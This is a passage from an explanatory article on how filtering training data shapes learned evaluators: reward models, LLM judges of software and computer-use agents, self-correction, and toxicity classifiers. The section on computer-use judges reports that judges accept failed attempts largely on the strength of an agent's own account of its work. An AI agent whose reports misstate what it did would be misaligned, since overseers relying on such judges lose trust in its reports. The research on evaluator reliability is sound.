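Results from *SWE-RM* suggest that length is a practical problem. In one of its tests, only 12.5% of attempts fitted within 32,000 tokens and 88.3% within 64,000. As Shum and colleagues extended their reward model's limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, the success rate of the attempts it selected rose from 67.4% to 74.4%. They also tried the SWE-Gym verifier, which has a 32,000-token limit, on a newer agent. The attempt it scored highest out of 32 succeeded 51.2% of the time, no better than a single attempt (51.6%).

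### Leniency in judges of computer use

Other judges make the same kind of error, though rarely to the same degree. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate websites, phones and desktop programs. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 attempts, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each model saw the agent's written thoughts and actions for the whole attempt and the last five screenshots.

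The 27 judges accepted three failed attempts for every successful one they rejected, and the strongest judges accepted two. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate, caught 88.9% of failures. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of successes but caught only 46.3% of failures. On 284 hard cases, mostly attempts on which the human annotators had disagreed, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 69.7% of failures and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5%.

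Sun and colleagues trace the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's account. When they removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots altered only 5–7% of verdicts, about as many as changed when they ran the same judge twice with some randomness. If an agent reports that it has saved a file, a judge that relies mostly on the report will tend to accept the claim.

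This explanation is compatible with one based on filtering. In a collection of successful attempts, "the file is saved" is nearly always true, so a model trained on them could learn to treat the statement as proof. But the researchers didn't examine the judges' training data, and not every judge was lenient. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards strictness, catching 87.2% of failures and accepting 80.9% of successes.

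They did show that training on failures can change the balance between catching failures and accepting successes. They collected attempts from many agents, deliberately included many failures, and labelled each attempt by the near-unanimous vote of strong judges. After supervised training on 96,600 examples and a round of reinforcement learning on failures that looked like successes, a 9-billion-parameter model caught 86.0% of failures, up from 59.9%, but accepted only 86.6% of successes, down from 98.9%.

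Balanced accuracy therefore rose by less than failure recall did, from 79.4% to 86.3%. On the hard cases, failure recall rose by 43.5 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 6. Much of the change came from the model answering "no" more often. Some robot simulators similarly began to predict failure more often without getting much better at telling good actions from bad. Some increase in "no" answers was still an improvement here, because the model had previously accepted 86% of the hard failures.

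The vote reintroduces the agreement filter, keeping about 85% of the attempts and dropping those on which the judges disagreed. The judges tend to make the same mistakes on hard attempts, so a failed attempt that they all accept would enter the data as a success.

### Two successes for every failure

Developers who keep failures have to decide how many to use. Shum and colleagues trained five versions of their reward model on the same amount of data but with different ratios of successes to failures. They tested each version on 32 attempts per task by each of two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, across the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rates, so lower is better. "Best of 32" is the share of tasks solved by the highest-scoring attempt.

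| Successes : failures | AUROC: Flash | AUROC: Max | Calibration error: Flash | Calibration error: Max | Best of 32: Flash | Best of 32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

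Training on two successes per failure gave the best calibration for both agents and the best result in every column but one. More failures are not always better, so the earlier results are not a reason to flood the training set with them.

However, the total amount of data was fixed, so every added failure replaced a success. Successes made up 67% of the data at 2:1 and only 11% at 1:8. The test therefore can't separate the harm of having more failures from the harm of having fewer successes. A developer with unused failures could add them without removing any successes, and the test didn't cover that case.

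The calibration result also depends partly on the share of successes in the training data, because a model learns from it how common success is. Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67% of the tasks, so its odds of success are about 2 to 1, the same as in the best training mixture. A model trained at 1:8 would understate those odds by a factor of 16 and would give an attempt with an even chance of success a score of about 6%. Adding a constant to the log-odds of every score, here log 16 ≈ 2.8, would correct this without retraining. But the share of successes doesn't fully explain the result. Qwen3-Coder-Flash solves 51.6% of the tasks, so the 1:1 mixture should have suited it best, and for both agents the 1:4 version was better calibrated than the 1:2 version.

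AUROC is a fairer measure here because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The 2:1 mixture still came out ahead, but only by 0.013 to 0.027. The differences in the last column are also small. The 1:4 version's lead over 2:1 on Qwen3-Coder-Max is four tasks out of 500.

The researchers stopped at 2:1 because they ran short of successes, so the best ratio could be higher. They did not test a training set without failures. They also varied the number of failures but not the kind, although a verifier would learn different things from a thousand attempts that crashed immediately than from a thousand patches that missed one edge case.

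A bad reward model can also improve selection of the best attempt. Shum and colleagues describe two early versions that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Their AUROCs differed by 0.095, and only the better one worked as a reward in reinforcement learning, while training with the other collapsed. The better version had a 2:1 ratio and the worse one 1:4, but the worse one also learned from a single agent and a single source of tasks. Given how little AUROC changed in the table, the ratio is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference.

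### Models that check their own work

Data without failures may also affect whether a model detects its own mistakes. People who write example answers for language models usually hand in polished ones, and few include a wrong step and its correction. A model trained to imitate these answers has few examples of self-correction to learn from.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the effect by putting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the researcher plants "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The blind spot is

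1 − P(correct final answer | error in the model's reply) / P(correct final answer | error in the user's message).

If a model recovers from 80% of errors that come from the user but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from trivial slips to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

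Tsui, who attributes the blind spot to the training data, counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in several datasets. The typical answer in ordinary collections of example answers contained none. The medians were 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Reasoning models, which train on such text or learn by trial and error, had little or no blind spot.

Word counts can only establish a correlation, so Tsui also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning model, which included mistakes and their corrections. This reduced the model's blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, but the model improved on mathematics problems, which suggests it learned a habit rather than new facts. After a control experiment, Tsui attributes much of the effect to the corrections, though not necessarily all of it.

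The other fix, which needed no training, was to add the word "Wait" after the planted error. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the models. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 11.7% correct answers to 86.8%, slightly more than with reasoning on.

### Missing skill or unused skill

The effect of "Wait" is hard to explain if the models couldn't correct errors at all, because the word carries no information about what went wrong. At least for planted errors, the models were able to make corrections but didn't do so unprompted.

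Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a different result in *Physics of Language Models, Part 2.2*, which controlled the data much more tightly. They trained small models from scratch on artificial grade-school mathematics problems. Some models were trained only on error-free solutions. Others were trained on the same amount of text, but with occasional wrong steps, each followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. The models trained on mistakes and corrections solved more new problems and did not pick up the habit of making mistakes.

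The researchers could usually tell from the internal activity of a model trained on error-free solutions when it had just made a mistake. But letting the model retry the step whenever this signal appeared improved its accuracy only slightly. Fine-tuning a small number of added parameters on corrections didn't teach it to correct itself either. The researchers concluded that correction is a separate skill that has to be learned during pretraining or through training close to that scale.

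Tsui also used light fine-tuning, and it worked. The difference in results most likely comes from the models' earlier training data. Llama had trained on a large part of the web, where people change their minds and correct each other, so a few thousand examples could bring out an ability it already had. The small models had not trained on corrections of any kind. If this explanation is right, cleaning the fine-tuning data mostly suppresses self-correction, which a developer can restore with light fine-tuning, while cleaning the pretraining data could prevent a model from learning it. Nobody has tested this by applying both kinds of filter to the same model.

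Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well models detect mistakes. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if they came from a user. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The errors they caught are ones they could have caught in their own work but didn't. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because even this change of role failed to bring out a skill they had, and the test can't distinguish the two. A low figure is expected because the collection excludes mistakes that the models had already noticed and fixed.

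Tsui suggests that developers could work around the blind spot by passing one model's output to another, so that the model checking for errors is not the one that made them. The result in *SWE-CRITIX* gives reason not to rely on this. Its base model was a reasoning model, the kind with little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. It was judging a different model's attempts, all included in the prompt, and still flagged only 51 failures.

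## Preference data with ties and disagreements removed

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Each comparison pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, so filtering can't remove all the rejected answers the way a success filter can remove every failure from a dataset of code or mathematics solutions. It does determine which kinds of rejected answer the reward model trains on. Developers often drop ties, close calls and pairs on which annotators disagree, so the remaining rejected answers tend to be plainly worse than the chosen ones.

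### How a reward model learns from a pair

The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score *r* and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(*a* beats *b*) = sigmoid(*r*ₐ − *r*_b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)).

Training minimises the negative log of the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. A gap of 0.2 between the two responses' scores corresponds to a probability of 0.55 for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to 0.88.

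The gap measures how reliably annotators prefer one answer, not how bad the other one is. Suppose two answers about a medicine differ only in the dose, and one dose is dangerous. If few annotators check the dose, their votes split almost evenly and the gap is small. By contrast, a rude but harmless answer may lose by a gap of 2.

A single vote on a close pair is weak evidence of which answer people prefer. To be fairly confident, a lab would need about 400 votes on the pair with a gap of 0.2, but fewer than ten on the pair with a gap of 2. But a reward model combines evidence across pairs, so 400 different pairs that each set a right dose against a wrong one, with one vote each, can teach it that doses matter. If the lab drops them all, the model has no evidence of how much a wrong dose should lower an answer's score, and its scores for the two answers in such a pair will depend on other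 differences, such as length or tone.

Filtering on votes also distorts the gaps. Suppose three annotators vote independently on each pair and the lab keeps only unanimous pairs. It keeps 26% of pairs with a gap of 0.2 and 69% of pairs with a gap of 2. Among the pairs it keeps, the odds that the votes favour the better answer are the original odds cubed, so the gaps appear to be 0.6 and 6. The scores keep their order, but the model becomes overconfident and trains on fewer close pairs.

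*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, describes a trade-off in how much the paired answers should differ, but doesn't test it. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but not subtle differences in truthfulness. If the answers are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

### Filters in documented pipelines

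*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families from five companies. In the clearest example of this filter, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) left out ties and every comparison in which the annotator had chosen the weakest available degree of preference, then weighted the remaining pairs equally. OpenAI's InstructGPT team encouraged annotators to mark ties but dropped the ties when training the reward model.

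Meta's Llama 2 team recorded four degrees of preference and trained the reward model to separate the scores of two responses more widely when the preference was stronger. For Llama 3, the company used all its preference data "after filtering out samples with similar responses". Filtering by similarity depends only on the texts, so it doesn't distort the score gaps as filtering by annotators' votes does. But it can remove pairs of answers that differ only in one detail, such as a drug's dose.

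Newer documentation contains much less detail. The Llama 4 model card mentions classifiers that select high-quality prompts and responses but doesn't describe them further. Chalkidis found no information about whether developers filter preference data for GPT-4 and its successors, or for the Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA filters its preference data. Three to five people compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, or mark that neither answer is valid. A single "neither" vote removes the pair, so the reward model can lose training examples in which both answers fail. For the other pairs, the team keeps the three votes that agree most and drops the pair if those votes differ by more than 2 points. It then averages the three votes and rounds the result. Pairs that round to zero stay in the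 public dataset but are left out of the reward model's training data.

Suppose three of five annotators prefer the first answer, while the other two check a date in it, find it wrong and prefer the second. The procedure discards the dissenting votes as outliers, and the training set records the answer with the wrong date as the unanimous choice.

The filter also affects what later researchers can learn about disagreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) withheld one annotator's vote at a time from this dataset and checked whether it agreed with the rest. Agreement was 100% when the other votes showed a medium or strong preference. The filter largely guarantees this result, because if one annotator gives a 2, any vote for the other response differs by at least 3 points, and the filter would already have removed the pair.

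Work from 2026 still removes ties and disagreements. *MAPES* (2026) starts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model scored the answers. It keeps 43,080 pairs that have complete ratings, an overall preference for the chosen answer and an acceptable length, then drops 5,417 of them because the chosen answer doesn't score higher on any of four qualities, such as truthfulness. Even *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which studies disagreement and uses the split of votes as a training label, discards pairs whose votes are tied.

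### What annotators disagree about

How much an evaluator loses when disagreements are removed depends on why annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that had kept each annotator's vote. Excluding slight differences, annotators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Most of these disagreements were about taste or unclear requests. The most common cause was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements analysed in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Neither answer is a failure, so removing the pair does little harm to an evaluator.

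Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that annotators either missed the errors or differed over how much they mattered. Multiplying these shares by each dataset's disagreement rate gives between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. This estimate is rough because it comes from small, hand-sorted samples, but it suggests that filtering out disagreements removes a modest number of subtle failures along with many differences of taste.

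Some disagreement also comes from people being inconsistent in their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If one person's choice changes that often, a disagreement between two people is weak evidence that either has noticed something.

Better checking could settle some of these cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways for people to check preference data. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points from a starting point of 71.0. Adding notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol that included search engines and other AI models as tools raised it to 3.2. These results suggest that annotators working from the text alone miss things a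 reward model could learn from, though the experiment didn't single out disputed pairs.

### Training on ties

A tie is also evidence, because it suggests that the gap is small. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension of Bradley–Terry with a parameter θ for how readily people call a tie:

P(*a* beats *b*) = e^*r*ₐ / (e^*r*ₐ + θe^*r*_b).

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the probability that *a* beats *b* and the probability that *b* beats *a*. With θ = 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. With θ = 2, annotators call a tie 33% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 15% of the time when it is 2.

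Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model underestimates reward gaps between answers if annotators must pick a winner in tied pairs and do so at random. With θ = 2, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.83. Dropping ties, which the theorem doesn't cover, has the opposite effect under the same formula, turning a gap of 2 into 2.52 and a gap of 0.2 into 0.27. Neither practice changes which answer scores higher, so in this idealised setting they harm calibration.

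The researchers had no human-labelled ties to train on, so they used two language models to find ties in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model marked 847 as ties and the other marked 3,553. As the share of ties in the training data rose, generators trained with the new formula won more often against generators trained with the old one. This supports using ties, but the researchers didn't test whether an evaluator trained on them gets better at spotting errors.

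Ordinary reward models rarely treat two answers as equal. Zhang and colleagues found that one leading model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave the answer it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning when most annotators called the pair a tie, compared with 84% when annotators agreed on a winner.

Putting the discarded votes back didn't solve this. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own model on every MultiPref vote instead of the majority's choice, its average confidence fell from 66% to 58% on ties, but it also fell from 79% to 67% on clear preferences. They had more success with a model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Its AUROC for telling disputed pairs from agreed ones was 0.16 higher than that of standard models.

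Annotator agreement can also indicate how large the gap should be. *ResponseRank* calculates agreement from all the votes on a pair, including ties and whether each preference was clear or slight, and uses it as the main signal of preference strength. A lab could use such a measure to treat a disputed pair as a weak preference instead of dropping it.

### Filtering with an existing reward model

Human votes are expensive, so many developers check preference labels with an existing reward model and drop the pairs where its ranking differs from the label. This can improve the labels, but it can also remove the examples that would have corrected the model's errors.

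Suppose the labels are right on 85% of 1,000 pairs, the old reward model is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The labels and the model agree on 710 pairs, of which 680 are labeled correctly and 30 incorrectly. Dropping the other 290 raises the accuracy of the labels from 85% to 96%. But on 170 of the dropped pairs, the label was right and the old model was wrong. The old model is wrong on only 30 of the remaining pairs, and their labels repeat its mistakes, so a new model could fit the filtered data perfectly by copying the old one.

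*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives a real example of a reward model scoring a wrong answer above the correct one. A filter based on that model would keep the pair with its label reversed.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead selected the pairs on which people in a given country differed from a general reward model. Reward models trained on these pairs, with extra weighting, predicted that country's preferences better on average than models trained on the same number of random pairs. The gains were largest for Mexico and Chile. Disputed pairs can therefore help a reward model learn cultural preferences, though the same may not be true for factual errors.

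*Skywork-Reward-V2* flips disputed labels instead of dropping the pairs, which is worthwhile only if the checking model is usually right when it disagrees with the label. In the example above, it would be right in 120 of 290 cases, so flipping would make the labels worse. The developers therefore asked people to judge samples of the kept and flipped pairs. The "best" model in the table was trained on labels from language models that were given human-checked examples, while the "gold" model was trained only on human-checked labels.

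| Models that decide | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| "Best" model alone | 78% | 79% |
| "Gold" model alone | 84% | 88% |
| "Best" and "gold" together | 86% | 92% |

The human-checked labels account for most of the improvement. The gold model alone does nearly as well as the two together, while combining two older models gives poor results.

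Flipping alone doesn't remove the circularity, because the flipped labels also depend on the checking models. An earlier stage removes it by looking for the reward model's mistakes. For every human-checked pair that the reward model gets wrong, the pipeline finds up to eight similar pairs and has language models relabel them, using human-checked examples as a guide. When the reward model gets a pair right, the pipeline finds fewer similar pairs the more confident the model was.

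An experiment on an early version of the data compared removing the pairs that failed the checks with reversing their labels. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the original pairs averaged 72.2 across six benchmarks. Removing the failed pairs raised this to 79.0, and adding them back with reversed labels raised it to 83.0. Extra data may account for part of the last gain, though adding more unchecked data had barely helped.

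Without human guidance, dropping disputed pairs gave 74.2 and flipping them gave 74.5. Flipping without human guidance did slightly worse than dropping in seven of the nine stages the developers measured.

This is good evidence that filtering out wrong labels can improve an evaluator. It doesn't show that removing correctly labelled close pairs is harmless, because the checks were meant to find mistaken preferences, not small differences.

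### Better generators from filtered pairs

Much of the evidence for filtering comes from generators. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public preference datasets with an existing reward model. In four of them, the model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. The researchers removed pairs whose labels conflicted with the model's scores, along with poor prompts, duplicates and low-scoring chosen answers, then added some instruction-following examples with prompts of only average quality. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the best of the original datasets.

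UltraMix was used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the generator. A Llama model trained on UltraMix averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 when trained on the best original dataset. A Qwen model averaged 62.1, compared with 59.6. Six other models also did best with UltraMix.

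These benchmarks measure whether the generator produces good answers, not whether it can recognise someone else's bad answer. A generator can learn to write correct code from clear examples without learning to find one wrong line in a long program. A DPO-trained model can act as an evaluator, because the change in an answer's probability during training works as a score. Djuhera and colleagues didn't test their models that way. The gain also came from several filters together, and they report that no single one was enough.

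Close pairs can harm a generator because DPO can lower the probability of both answers when they are nearly identical. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, trained a generator with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three bands of score difference, and the closest pairs gave the worst results. This drop in probability doesn't affect a separate reward model, which only assigns scores to text.

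About half of the UltraFeedback pairs differ by less than one rating point, so removing close pairs can discard much of the dataset. Pang and colleagues got better results by keeping the 7,387 closest pairs but training the generator only to imitate the chosen answer in each. This is a sensible way to use those pairs for a generator, but it discards the rejected answers, so for an evaluator it is a success filter.

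In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), discarding the closest 90% of pairs made a generator much worse at following instructions. The paper takes this as a sign that some harder pairs are useful, but losing nine tenths of the data could also explain the drop.

### Tests on reward models

A few experiments measure the reward model itself, and some favour filtering. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), reward models learned more from clear HH-RLHF pairs than from ambiguous ones. A generator also did better when its reward model was trained only on clear pairs than when it was trained on all pairs. This supports removing ambiguous pairs for general use, though a general measure of preference may not show whether filtering makes performance worse on rare, subtle errors.

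The simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is weaker evidence because it shows the harm of corrupted labels. Reward models led to worse choices when a larger share of the comparisons used to train them had near-even odds. But the researchers made these comparisons by replacing the true odds with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, regardless of the answers' quality. In a genuine close pair, the odds are near even because the answers' scores are close, so the pair still carries information.

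Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, tested nearly the opposite of the usual filter. They used an existing language model to rank pairs by how strongly it favoured the chosen answer, and trained reward models on the lowest 10%. Pairs on which the model preferred the rejected answer ranked lowest, followed by close ones. The table gives the accuracy of these reward models on two parts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Chat-Hard contains difficult comparisons of chat answers, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

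| Training data | Chat-Hard: hardest 10% | Chat-Hard: random 10% | Chat-Hard: all pairs | Reasoning: hardest 10% | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 77.9% | 64.3% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 71.0% | 69.4% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

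On Chat-Hard, reward models trained on the hardest pairs beat those trained on random pairs in all four datasets, and beat those trained on the full data in three. If disputed pairs were mostly mislabelled, training on them should have made the reward model worse. But on Reasoning, the hardest pairs gave worse results than random pairs in three of the four datasets and worse results than the full data in all four. With the Skywork data, the drop from the full dataset was 22 points. Reasoning covers mathematics and code, where subtle errors matter most, so these results are a reason not to train mainly on disputed pairs.

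Qi and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the remaining 90%, which would have been closer to what labs do. RewardBench also has faults. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some Chat-Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, and that correct and incorrect mathematics solutions sometimes differ in formatting.

Filtering doesn't necessarily ruin an evaluator. HelpSteer3's best reward model, trained on the heavily filtered data, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 10 points above earlier models. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge content when the style of the answers varies. But the researchers didn't train a version on the unfiltered votes, so we don't know how much the filter hurt performance, if at all.

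Overall accuracy can also hide damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF pairs. With 30% of labels swapped, one reward model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly, although swapping about 16% had already halved its average score gap. If a filter makes a reward model worse at judging a small class of errors, the damage could be even harder to notice.

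A direct test would be to train the same reward model with and without the close and disputed pairs, then compare how well the two versions detect the subtle errors in RM-Bench or RewardBench 2. None of these studies ran that test. The Skywork experiment comes closest, but it reports only an average across benchmarks and removes pairs because their labels look wrong. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those on disputed pairs, so other researchers could run the comparison.

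## Quality and toxicity filters on web text

Unlike filters on preference data, filters on web text affect an evaluator indirectly, through the pretrained model underlying it. A lab that turns such a model into a toxicity classifier still trains it on thousands of labelled insults, but the classifier may perform worse because the pretraining data contained few.

### From a web page to a pretraining corpus

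Many developers start building their training data from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It might include a recipe page where one commenter swears at another and a third tells the first to apologise.

The simplest filters are word lists and rules. The original version of C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl, left out every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. If a commenter swore at someone on a recipe page and another commenter rebuked them, this filter would remove the recipe, the insult and the rebuke. An evaluator would then lose the rebuke, which is a person's judgment of the insult in context. Rules test only the form of the text. One common rule requires at least two occurrences of everyday words such as "the" or "with", and another drops pages with many repeated lines. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied these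 rules separately to a sample of Common Crawl. About 50% of the text remained after the first and about 45% after the second.

The developer next trains a quality classifier to distinguish reference texts from ordinary web pages. Google's references for PaLM were Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and Meta's for LLaMA were pages cited in Wikipedia. The classifier scores every page by its resemblance to the references, and the developer discards pages that score below a chosen threshold. The recipe might fail this filter even without the swearing, because comment threads don't read like an encyclopedia. The filtering for DCLM-Baseline, a widely used corpus built with rules, deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2.1% of Mohri and colleagues' sample.

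The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) places toxicity filtering last in the usual order of filtering steps. Many developers use a classifier for this step too, trained on people's labels instead of reference texts. Perspective, a public tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on labelled forum comments and scores text from 0 to 1. Its documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, instead removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, regardless of how toxic that language's web pages were overall. They trained their classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples. Toxicity classifiers are themselves learned evaluators, and training them takes many examples of the kind of text they remove.

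### Toxicity filters and toxicity classifiers

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of such filters by pretraining 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered text. They started with C4 without its word-list filter and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include books, code and court opinions. At each of five thresholds, they removed every document with a higher Perspective score and trained a model on the rest.

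To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model to classify labelled text and measured its AUROC on held-out examples. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, ToxiGen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups, and the two rounds of DynaHate contain hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier. To test generation, they had each model continue each prompt 25 times without fine-tuning. The last column of the table gives the probability that Perspective classified at least one continuation of a harmless prompt as toxic.

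| Removed from C4 | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages (below 0.06) | 92.2% | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 49.6% |
| Nothing | 100% | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.890 | 0.842 | 41.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 0.904 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.839 | 40.3% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.861 | 0.828 | 34.8% |
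| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 30.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.821 | 0.756 | 19.8% |
| Pages with a listed word | 78.6% | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.870 | 0.818 | 31.8% |

Stricter filters reduced both toxic generation and the ability to recognise toxicity. Relative to the unfiltered model, the strictest filter lowered recognition by an average of 5.2% and the measures of toxic generation by 52%. On the Pile, the same threshold lowered recognition by 2.7% and toxic generation by 31%. The crude word list reduced toxic generation and recognition about as much as the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, which removed a similar amount of text.

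At ordinary thresholds, filtering only slightly reduces the model's ability to recognize toxicity. Removing a quarter of C4 lowered scores by 0.006 on ToxiGen and 0.023 on the fourth round of DynaHate. Most of the loss appears on DynaHate at the strictest threshold, where the share of toxic–harmless pairs that the model put in the wrong order rose from 15.8% to 24.4%. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this, since ToxiGen is also meant to be hard and its score barely changed.

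Some of these differences are within the noise. The paper lists two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, and they differ by 0.019 on Social Bias Frames, about as much as the strictest filter lowered the score on that test. Average recognition is steadier. In both corpora it fell at every step from the loosest threshold to the strictest, which is unlikely to be chance.

A filter also shrinks the corpus, but the loss seems to depend more on what the filter removes than on how much. In other experiments by Longpre and colleagues, removing the *least* toxic 8% of C4 improved recognition on all four tests. Dropping books from the Pile, 7% of the text and the source with the most profanity, led to a 1.3% loss, while dropping biomedical papers, 15% of the text, led to a 0.2% loss.

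Quality filters had the opposite effect from toxicity filters. When Longpre and colleagues kept only the 46% of C4 that most resembled the reference texts, recognition of toxic text rose by 1.8%. (The caption on the full results describes a fall, but the figures show a rise.) Toxic generation also rose, by 9.6%. This may be because the reference texts include books. Novels are well edited but often contain swearing, and toxic pages in these corpora scored higher for quality than harmless ones did. A lab therefore can't tell from a filter's name whether it removes text that a given evaluator will need. It is also hard to guess from the pages removed. Academic and biomedical text scored low for quality, yet the quality filter helped most on questions in those fields.

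All of these recognition scores were measured after fine-tuning on labelled toxic text for 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. Fine-tuning therefore didn't fully make up for what the filter had removed, though more labels might close a gap of 0.006. Longpre and colleagues didn't test recognition before fine-tuning or vary the number of labelled examples, so their experiment can't show how much of the loss fine-tuning recovered.

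The fall in toxic generation is large but may be overstated, because Perspective both filtered the training pages and scored the continuations. Abuse that Perspective misses would stay in the training data, where the model would learn from it, and would go uncounted in the output. The recognition tests don't have this problem because their labels come from the datasets.

### Adding toxic text to the mixture

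*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication on a newer model, though it adds toxic text instead of filtering it out. Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs for each mixture.

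Two of their results concern recognition, and neither involved fine-tuning the model. In the first, they gave the model four worked examples and asked whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan in the training data, up to 25%. In the second, they studied attention heads, the many small components through which a language model processes text. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from the head's activity whether the text was toxic. A probe succeeds only if a flat boundary already separates toxic from harmless texts in that activity. Average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points higher in a model with 25% 4chan than in one with none. This difference is small, and because the interval comes from comparing the heads of two models, it is weak evidence of how another training run would turn out. The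 clearer change was that more heads detected toxicity with high accuracy in the model trained on 4chan.

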